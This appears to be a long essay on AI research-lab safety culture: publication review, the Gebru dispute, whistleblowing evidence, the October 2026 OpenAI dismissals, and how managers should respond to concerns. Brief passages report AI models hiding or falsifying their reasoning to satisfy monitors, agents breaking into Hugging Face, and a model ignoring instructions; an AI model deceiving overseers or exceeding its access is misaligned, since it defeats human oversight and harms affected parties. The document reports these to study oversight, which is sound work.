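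A separate ethics review had more force. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the conference sent 13 papers to ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data. Such decisions matter partly because publication can make bad research look legitimate. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) gives the example of a published system that supposedly detected people's sexual orientation. Leading researchers debunked it, but it still got a lot of media attention, and its publication led many people to think wrongly that it was sound.

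#### What NeurIPS asks now

The organisers replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and asks authors to consider potential harms, but it no longer requires a separate section on them. Any discussion of harms in the paper counts towards the page limit, so it leaves less room for the results.

The checklist instructions reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tell authors to answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and to add one or two sentences of explanation. The organisers reject papers without the checklist before review, but "no" is an acceptable answer. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, gave that answer on broader impacts and candidly explained that it had discussed benefits but no harms. *Ethics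 Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that such a long checklist makes researchers think of ethics as bureaucracy.

The handbook gives the newcomer's team more practical help. Authors who expose a security weakness should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, and anyone releasing a model with a high risk of misuse should control how people use it. The checklist guidance in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) also suggests publishing defences along with attacks. But under the handbook, every paper should include enough information for others to reproduce the results. When that information is the dangerous part, the authors have to decide which guideline to set aside.

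### Review inside companies

A company can stop a paper before it reaches a conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The story drew on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers who often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company blocked some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models.

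According to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, Google DeepMind says that its researchers now find out early what they can publish, so they waste less effort, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. An early answer would help a newcomer more than a refusal three weeks before the deadline.

Elsewhere the process seems less settled. Some of the researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed said their companies were starting to involve them in formal reviews, usually before releasing code or putting research into a product. One had found a conversation with the company's lawyers useful but confusing enough to need "a translator". Holding back a paper also does little good if the company has already shipped what the paper describes. Another researcher said that by the time a paper describing a model's limitations came out, the product team had already built the model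 into new features.

The same question arises on a larger scale with models, because a company can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) after publishing them. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it filtered some material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. It also trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Companies can also withhold a whole model, and *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some staff want them to.

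### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

A well-known dispute over company review of research began at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside researchers on the risks of large language models. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft covered the energy the models use, the abusive language in training data too large to check, the other research the models draw attention away from, and how easily their fluent text could mislead people. Google told her to withdraw the paper. On 2 December she announced that the company had forced her out.

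Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published emails from both sides. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. For two months, she wrote, the policy staff only asked her for updates. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within about a week. The criticisms were in a confidential document that her manager could read to her, but she was not allowed to know who had written it. She sent a detailed reply, which she said the company ignored.

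Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave a different account. He said the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks' notice, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. According to Dean, the reviewers then found that it ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient and less biased. He wrote that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review, and that the company had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had only asked to negotiate her last day after her holiday.

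The two accounts are partly compatible, since Gebru could have told the policy staff months ahead and still entered the finished paper into the formal process too late. Dean's reason for rejecting the paper is harder to accept as ordinary practice. MIT Technology Review noted that the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the work on efficiency and bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review", though his experience alone doesn't show how Google treated everyone's papers.

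Neither email suggests that the paper would help anyone do harm. Dean's account was that Google was enforcing a standard of scholarship, and Gebru's was that it was silencing a critic. Neither amounts to withholding a result because it is dangerous. But staff who watched the dispute could easily have learned to distrust any review. More than 1,400 of them signed a letter of protest. The paper still came out at a conference in 2021, and Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* records that Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, also lost her position.

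### Telling caution from commercial secrecy

Google had introduced another layer of review that year. Dave and Dastin, reporting for Reuters in December 2020, described a "sensitive topics" process in which researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on dozens of subjects, from face analysis to the oil industry. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through it. A senior manager told researchers writing about systems that recommend content to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. Their draft had included concerns about disinformation and unfair results. The published version instead contained the claim that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness.

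A third, more revealing paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the researchers removed a passage on how this might break copyright or privacy law, and Google published the rest. A reviewer worried about misuse would have looked first at the method for extracting people's data, but the removed passage was the one most likely to interest somebody suing the company. A company may reasonably not want engineers to give legal opinions in its name, but that isn't a safety reason either.

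Motives for withholding a result are often mixed, because a weakness in a leading model is both dangerous and embarrassing, so it is more useful to ask who still receives the information. A company that fears misuse has a reason to tell its rivals privately so they can fix the same fault, while a company protecting its lead keeps the information from rivals above all. By that test, the reported embargo at Google DeepMind looks mainly commercial. One of its researchers could not imagine the company now publishing the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and the reports attribute the change to competition rather than danger.

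Withholding results can also directly undermine safety. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released a six-page safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model publicly available. British lawmakers called the delay a breach of trust and complained that the document lacked substance on outside testing. Google DeepMind defended its approach. A summary of who had tested the model would have been of little use to an attacker, whatever the cause of the delay. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Evaluators may well come across real trade secrets, but if the company decides what else to cut, readers can't tell whether a favorable report had unfavorable findings removed.

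A company could make its motives easier to check by logging every paper it delays and letting an outsider read the log. Each entry would give the reason for the delay, who decided on it and when the decision will be reviewed. Suppose reviewers had held back 10 of 40 papers that criticised the company's products (25%) and 2 of 160 others (about 1%). The difference wouldn't prove suppression, because papers about weaknesses are more likely to contain something an attacker could use. The outsider would have to read the ten papers to judge whether the delays were justified.

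### What researchers believe and where they learn it

Researchers seem open to restraint in principle. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though someone can be concerned about these risks and still want to publish everything.

More direct evidence comes from an older survey. Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences and surveyed 524 of them in September and October 2019, just before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Of those who answered, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publication, though only 20% agreed strongly. The question described the review as an informed and serious discussion, which is hard to oppose. Support might have been lower for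 a review that could delay the respondent's own paper.

Of the same researchers, 84% said that authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said they must always share the trained model. Many might therefore accept a trimmed paper like the newcomer's. Researchers in companies and universities did not differ significantly in what they thought authors should share, which is weak evidence against the idea that employers shape this belief. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, since company staff may believe in sharing but not be free to do it.

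There is some evidence that supervisors pass the norm on. Several junior researchers interviewed for *That's important, but* relied on their advisers to notice possible harms. One described an adviser who turned down a research idea at the start of the doctorate because people might misuse it. Another said that after enough time in the community "you get to know those norms implicitly". But new faculty members felt unprepared themselves, and one said they were "incredibly ill-equipped" to meet this responsibility. Some professors assumed that students had already learned what they needed in ethics courses, so junior and senior researchers may each be relying on the other.

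Employers can teach the opposite lesson without meaning to. One junior researcher in Deng and colleagues' study worried that people, especially those under 18, might misuse a face-swapping algorithm, but kept quiet to avoid being "a buzz killer" when the manager was excited about the work. Another said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics staff had discouraged colleagues from raising negative effects with their managers. These are only a few of the 25 participants, but their accounts fit how the newcomer would have seen teams treat bad news before a release.

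Nobody seems to have studied whether people learn restraint from the informal habits of the AI safety community, such as showing a draft to a trusted colleague before posting it. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to support review before publication. In the 2025 survey, safety researchers agreed more strongly than other groups that technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks, averaging 4.7 on a five-point scale compared with 3.7 to 4.0 for the others. Both results could be selection effects, since people who are already cautious may be drawn to the field.

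A team could teach people when to hold back a result by practising on old papers. Everyone would write down what they would have released, to whom and when, before anyone senior spoke. Newcomers could then compare answers with their supervisor, who would have to explain reasoning that supervisors often leave unspoken.

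## How a team responds when someone raises a concern

Suppose the newcomer sends the logs to the manager in charge of the release without waiting for the supervisor. The rest of the team soon hears about it. If the manager thanks the newcomer and asks somebody to check the test, colleagues learn that they can raise a half-formed worry ten days before a launch. They learn to keep such worries to themselves if the manager instead stops inviting the newcomer to planning meetings, regardless of any assurances in the handbook.

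Researchers have studied this kind of learning in other industries. At AI companies, the evidence comes mainly from public disputes, mostly at OpenAI, in which the company and its former staff disagree about what happened.

### Why people keep quiet

Amy Edmondson, who had studied drug errors in hospitals, later worked with James Detert on why employees stay silent. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson describe five beliefs about speaking up that people rarely state or test:

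- The boss will take a suggestion as personal criticism.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You should not go over the boss's head.
- You should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms your career.

The newcomer could easily hold all five. The supervisor may have designed the test, the evidence comes from a few runs out of several hundred, and writing to the release manager means bypassing the supervisor, who is travelling.

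Detert and Edmondson drew these beliefs from interviews with about 190 employees of a large technology company. They then surveyed other workers and found that people who held the beliefs more strongly were more likely to keep quiet. In an earlier article, *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007), they reported that about half of the interviewees did not feel safe speaking up, although the company had formal channels for complaints. Staff told each other stories about people who had spoken up and then suddenly disappeared from the company.

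Some of those stories may have been wrong, since people leave companies for many reasons. But an employee who believes them stays silent and never finds out how the boss would have reacted, so one frightening story can persist through several changes of management.

Studies of layoffs provide more direct evidence about onlookers. Brockner and colleagues (1987), in *Survivors' Reactions to Layoffs*, found that people who kept their jobs became less committed to their employer if they identified with their laid-off colleagues and thought the company had compensated those colleagues badly. A layoff is not a punishment for speaking up, but in both cases the remaining staff can see how the employer treats someone like them.

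### Who reports and who suffers for it

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had reported. This is another sign that stated intentions are a weak guide to behaviour. Retaliation depended more on the situation, such as how far supervisors supported the whistleblower, than on who the whistleblower was. If the same is true at AI companies, they would gain more by changing how managers respond than by hiring braver researchers.

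Estimates of how often retaliation happens depend heavily on whom researchers count. In the National Business Ethics Survey (2013), 21% of American workers who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. The rate is much higher among well-known whistleblowers. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, spanning 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. Seventeen of the whistleblowers (57%) certainly suffered retaliation, and three more may have, but information is missing, so the rate could be as high as 67%.

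Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% of the 30 whistleblowers, made little or no difference to 23–40%, and helped 17–30%. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

Beri and Baker also recorded why these people had hesitated. Fear of retaliation was a factor in at least 43% of cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was a factor in at least 40%.

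Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they included only successful, well-known cases. Someone whose employer fixed the problem after the first report would rarely become a famous whistleblower, so the sample can't show that organisations ignore internal reports until people give up on them. The figures show what can happen when a dispute escalates, but anyone using them to judge the danger of showing a manager some odd logs would greatly overestimate it.

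### Exit agreements and open letters in 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that people who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred staff from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, chief executive Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the agreement. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity and would not do so, and it released former staff from the promise.

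People who stayed at OpenAI saw colleagues leave without saying anything critical. Because the agreement behind this was secret, they could easily have mistaken the silence for contentment.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on long-term dangers from AI, also resigned that May and wrote publicly that the company should spend much more of its effort on safety and security. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the company disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across other groups. Its leaders added that they would accept release delays if a model needed more time to meet their safety standard.

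The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" followed in June. Eleven of its signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. The letter, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. It also asked them not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. The signatories would reply that confidentiality agreements prevented them, but readers still had little information with which to judge the accusation.

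OpenAI's response, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed out that staff already had an anonymous hotline. In a later letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked the company to describe its rules against retaliation and say who received the reports. That August, Kokotajlo, who had by then left the company, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

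Another former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a dispute that closely resembles one that took place two years later. The blogger thezvi summarises his account in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that spies could steal the company's secrets and, after a security incident, shared it with the board. He said HR gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, officially for sharing a document with outside researchers. He said the document contained nothing sensitive and that colleagues often asked outsiders for comments in this way. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

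### Before the October 2026 dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her over a discrimination complaint, which she denied, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work. Colleagues could see that she had objected and that she had lost her job, but they had no good way to tell whether the two were connected.

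People can also learn from someone who speaks up and is widely heard. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were endangering everyone by racing to build more powerful models. *‘AI could kill all humans’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that within days American lawmakers were calling for new rules. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify on 5 October.

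Other employees of AI companies began to write openly about their fears. Mikita Balesni of OpenAI put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. Balesni's colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that the company allowed him to say so. The timing fits the idea that one visible example encourages others to speak. But Coxon's warning came during a summer of security incidents, which gave many people the same reason to speak.

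### Three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Three weeks after Korbak's post, OpenAI dismissed him, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check what a model is doing. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

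#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said on 1 October that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also described a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, after the researchers objected publicly, the company said they had broken clear policies and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company added that its work required a high degree of trust.

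OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three fired employees mishandled or whom they gave it to. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 2 October that the violations included work with an outside evaluator. A week later, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

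#### The researchers' account

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. In the letter and in separate posts, they also described what the company had told each of them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
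| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and executives knew about the work, he checked in with his managers, and he removed sensitive details |
| Jasmine Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Korbak said the company gave him the reason only verbally, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. All three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology publication. They also mentioned a rumour about a board-level memo, which they said the company had never raised with them.

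#### Weighing the two accounts

Several facts support OpenAI's account. The three had criticised the company openly for weeks, and so had many others who kept their jobs. Korbak and colleagues themselves note that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the pace of AI development, and they mention no one who suffered for signing. A company has good reason to protect material from an investigation into its worst security failure, and employers often avoid publishing details of individual misconduct cases. If the three did break important rules, publishing the details could harm them as well as the company.

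Korbak and Balesni say the reasons they were given for their dismissal involved contact with outside safety organisations. Helping an evaluator find out what went wrong is a way of raising a concern, even if it isn't public speech. So OpenAI could truthfully deny that it punished anyone for speaking out, and the two men could still be right that they lost their jobs for working closely with evaluators. Wang's case is different because an employer can treat reading an executive's email as a serious matter regardless of the employee's views on safety. Whether it was a fair reason to dismiss her depends on whether the access records support her account.

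Koch (2026) is much harder on OpenAI in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with two co-authors. On 12 September, Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI had signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside evaluator. Koch argues that the company promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. But a company that promises access can still decide which employee sends which document. Koch also helps AI whistleblowers and campaigns for stronger oversight, so the commentary does not come from a neutral observer.

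The dispute had changed little by 23 October, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* reported the same two positions.

### When a rule and a habit cover the same act

Both sides may be right about Korbak's contact with METR, because the same email can break a written rule and follow the team's normal practice. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for every document that leaves it. During an urgent investigation, the technical contact sends the evaluator several files a day and mentions them at the daily meeting. Nobody objects, and the investigation goes well. The contact has broken the rule dozens of times while doing a demanding job the way everyone expected.

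OpenAI has stressed that its policies were clear. The researchers wrote that they acted within "the working norms of the time", during an incident without precedent. To judge between these accounts, an outsider would need the text of the rule in force when Korbak sent the information, any approvals or warnings, and evidence of how the company treated others who did the same. Neither side's public statements provide enough of this. If managers knew about the habit and accepted it, that would be a strong argument for a warning before a dismissal, but it would not be a defence if Korbak hid what he was sending.

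Colleagues have to draw their own conclusions before anyone settles the matter. A researcher who trusts OpenAI will take more care over confidential documents, while one who trusts the three may stop answering evaluators' questions. Someone who doesn't fully believe either account can't tell what is allowed, so the safest choice is to talk to outsiders as little as possible. A vague explanation can therefore discourage contact that the company says it wants.

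Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns could be next. Korbak and colleagues probably know many of these people, but they had strong reason to see the dismissals as an attack on openness, and they did not say how many colleagues had told them they were afraid. Their request that OpenAI set out how staff may work with outside organisations makes sense under either account of the dismissals. OpenAI could protect its secrets and give staff fair warning by listing who may share what with which evaluator and announcing when it will start enforcing the rules.

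### Resignations and anonymous sources

David Robinson, who had led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the same week and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson called his former colleagues smart people who try to make good choices, but wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) adds that Robinson cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

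OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models. The reply addresses some of Robinson's concerns, but it doesn't show whether he had raised them inside the company or what answer he got. Onlookers need to know this because they may expect to fail too if a respected colleague tried for a year and then gave up, but they learn little about the internal channels from a colleague who never tried.

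In November, Mills reported on internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with them. Many employees had come to believe that the companies could not safely release their strongest unreleased models, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Sources said the models had become hard to control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy monitors. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits first, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

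OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so went against its own interests.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a small share of the staff of two large companies, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. Their accounts show that employees were still debating these questions inside the companies weeks after the dismissals at OpenAI, so the dismissals had not silenced everyone. Some evidently felt they also needed to tell a reporter, perhaps because they doubted that executives were listening or thought the public had a right to know.

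### Concerns that led to action

OpenAI staff saw a very different example in the week of the dismissals. The Straits Times reports that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. According to Constantin, Astra had failed the company's safety tests. OpenAI launched a different model at its developer conference on 29 September. The testers learned that their results could stop a launch even days before a conference.

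This is the clearest recent case of a company acting on an internal warning, but it is unclear from the news reports who found the problem or whether anyone had to argue for the cancellation. An unreliable model is also bad for business, so cancelling it was easier than cancelling one that customers would have loved. In another example, Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. The company is the only source for this, and it did not say whether an employee had asked for the delay.

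Evidence from other industries suggests that companies settle many concerns internally. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through internal systems. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Perhaps managers heard about problems early and fixed them. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so the reports might not have caused the difference.

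### Why the public cases mislead

Concerns that end well rarely make the news. Suppose a company receives 200 concerns and handles 180 well and 20 badly. Journalists report on two of the 180 and eight of the 20. A newspaper reader would then see ten cases, eight of them (80%) handled badly, although the company mishandled only 10% of all concerns.

The cases outsiders never hear about may also be worse than the public ones. OpenAI's exit agreements kept critics quiet until one person refused to sign. A researcher whose manager stops giving them interesting projects has no dismissal to report, and people who never dared to raise a concern leave no case at all.

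Comparing companies is difficult for the same reason. Most of these disputes involve OpenAI, but its staff have also been unusually free to criticise it in public, as Korbak wrote before he lost his job. More disputes on record can be a sign of openness, as with the error counts in Edmondson's hospital units.

A newcomer gets a similarly distorted picture inside the company. They will hear about the person a guard walked out of the building, but probably not about the 20 people who asked a manager to check something and got a sensible answer. The manager who receives the newcomer's logs can correct that picture.

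### What to do on receiving a concern

The manager can respond in four steps. No AI company has published a test of them, so the evidence for each comes from other workplaces.

#### Acknowledge it

The manager should reply within a day, thank the newcomer, name the person who will look at the logs and say when to expect an answer. A short reply is enough, such as "I have the logs, Priya will rerun the test, and I'll tell you by Thursday whether it affects the release." Company policies may not set a deadline for answering a safety concern, so the manager should choose one that falls before the launch.

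Asking for better evidence first would confirm the belief that people need solid data before they may speak. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, found that employees of a restaurant chain spoke up more when they saw their manager as open to ideas. Managers may also become more open when their staff bring them useful ideas, so this is only modest evidence that a friendly reply produces more reports. But a reply takes almost no effort, and it matters to the person waiting for it, since reporting can be very stressful. Beri and Baker cite a study in which 13 of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry described stress-related health problems, although they were in far more serious disputes than the newcomer.

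#### Have someone independent investigate

The investigator should be someone who did not design the test and who loses nothing if the release is delayed. If the concern is about the manager, someone else has to take over the case.

American aviation is a good example of why independence matters. When the Federal Aviation Administration set up a system for reporting safety problems in 1975, many pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over the reports the following year. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has lasted half a century, but NASA's takeover and the protection from penalties came at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each helped it last.

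A person who raises a concern may also have broken a rule, for instance by sending a log to an outside expert. The manager should then ask different people to look into the concern and the possible violation, and should not let the second inquiry delay the first. If the company imposes a penalty, it should give the reason in writing and compare the case with how it has treated others. These precautions would have left much less room for rumour about OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers, though they would not have settled whether the company was right to dismiss them.

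#### Answer the person

The newcomer needs to hear what the investigator found, what the manager decided and why. If the manager decides to release the model anyway, the newcomer should also hear what evidence would change that decision and where they can take the concern next.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 samples and found that people resented bad outcomes less when they considered the procedure fair. Most of that research concerned matters such as pay and layoffs. A researcher who believes that a model could kill people may not be satisfied by a fair hearing, and shouldn't have to be. But if the team explains its decision, the researcher can at least check the reasoning and see that somebody read the logs.

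#### Tell the team what changed

Colleagues can learn from a good response only if they hear about it. If the newcomer agrees, the manager can take two minutes at the next meeting to describe the concern, the investigation and the result, leaving out the newcomer's name if they prefer. NASA does something similar for pilots with a monthly newsletter based on their reports. A company could also send round a short summary of settled cases every few months, so that staff wouldn't hear only the dramatic stories.

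Three months after a newcomer raises a concern, the manager should check again whether they still get good projects and invitations to meetings. Exclusion often comes after the initial thanks, and from people other than those who thanked the newcomer.

The team should also hear about false alarms. Suppose the investigator finds that a bug in the test caused the gaps in the log and that the model never touched the logging tool. The manager can tell the team, thank the newcomer for finding the bug, and ask them to help fix the test. Everyone then sees that a colleague was wrong about the danger and didn't suffer for raising it.

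## Measuring whether the norm has taken hold

The newcomer sent the logs to the manager, but one report doesn't show whether the next newcomer would do the same. An AI company can easily give plenty of figures to a safety lead, board member or outside auditor who wants to find out, but most of those figures can look good even where people keep quiet about problems.

### Courses and awareness of the channel

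Course completion is the easiest figure to collect and probably the least informative. A company can reach 100% by locking people's laptops until they click through the slides. Low attendance at a voluntary course may be a sign of fear. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. That is a single account, but an assessor can check for the same problem by asking who receives the attendance list.

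It is more useful to know whether staff can find the reporting channel. Many will say they can because they vaguely remember an email about it, so the assessor should ask a random sample of staff to open the form on the spot.

The reporting channel also has to work, because an employee can know where to report and still reach nobody. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested this by sending four inquiries about possible misconduct to each of nearly 250 companies. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page.

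### Anonymous surveys

Surveys can reach people who noticed a problem and never reported it, but the results depend heavily on the question. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so letting an inflated sales figure pass once counts the same as hiding a dangerous test result. It also didn't cover how often the same people did speak up.

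A better survey would cover whether people had noticed anything in the past three months that could cause harm, and whether they had told anyone. The answers would show what share of the people who noticed something told no one.

Survey results also depend on who responds. If 60% of staff respond and 80% of them feel safe raising concerns, but only 40% of those who didn't respond feel safe, the true figure for the company is 64%. In a team of eight, people may doubt that a survey is anonymous if it asks for their role and start date.

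AIWI developed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and where people can take them. To filter out impostors, AIWI includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It also promises not to rank companies, which removes one reason to flatter or attack an employer. But respondents don't have to name their company, so the survey may reveal little about any particular company.

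AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results yet. It tells respondents that it collects no metadata, but says it checks for fake responses partly by monitoring "metadata on survey completion". It may mean two different kinds of data, but people who fear being identified are likely to notice the apparent contradiction.

### From knowing the channel to using it

An assessor could combine survey answers to estimate the share of staff who would report a serious problem. At an imaginary company, 60% of staff know the reporting channel. Half of them trust it, meaning they think that using it is safe and that someone will act on the report. Of those who trust it, 70% think reporting is their duty. The estimate is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21%.

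The company can try to improve any of these figures:

| Change | Know the channel | Trust it | Think reporting is their duty | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 70% | 21% |
| More knowledge | 90% | 50% | 70% | 31.5% |
| More trust | 60% | 80% | 70% | 33.6% |
| Both | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50.4% |

Raising trust by 30 percentage points helps slightly more than raising knowledge by the same amount because trust starts lower. But the company could probably raise knowledge within a week by showing everyone the form, while building trust might take years and a few well-handled cases. Even among the determined whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, many doubted that anyone would act.

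The calculation assumes that everyone who passes all three steps reports and that nobody else does. In practice, some people will tell a manager without knowing about any channel, and others will pass all three steps and then lose their nerve. The calculation also assumes that people who have just heard of the channel trust it as much as those who already knew about it. If only 30% of the newly informed trusted it, raising knowledge to 90% would bring the total to 27.3% instead of 31.5%. A real company would have to measure each of these figures, and its staff would probably be too optimistic in predicting their own behaviour.

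### Why a rise in reports can be good news

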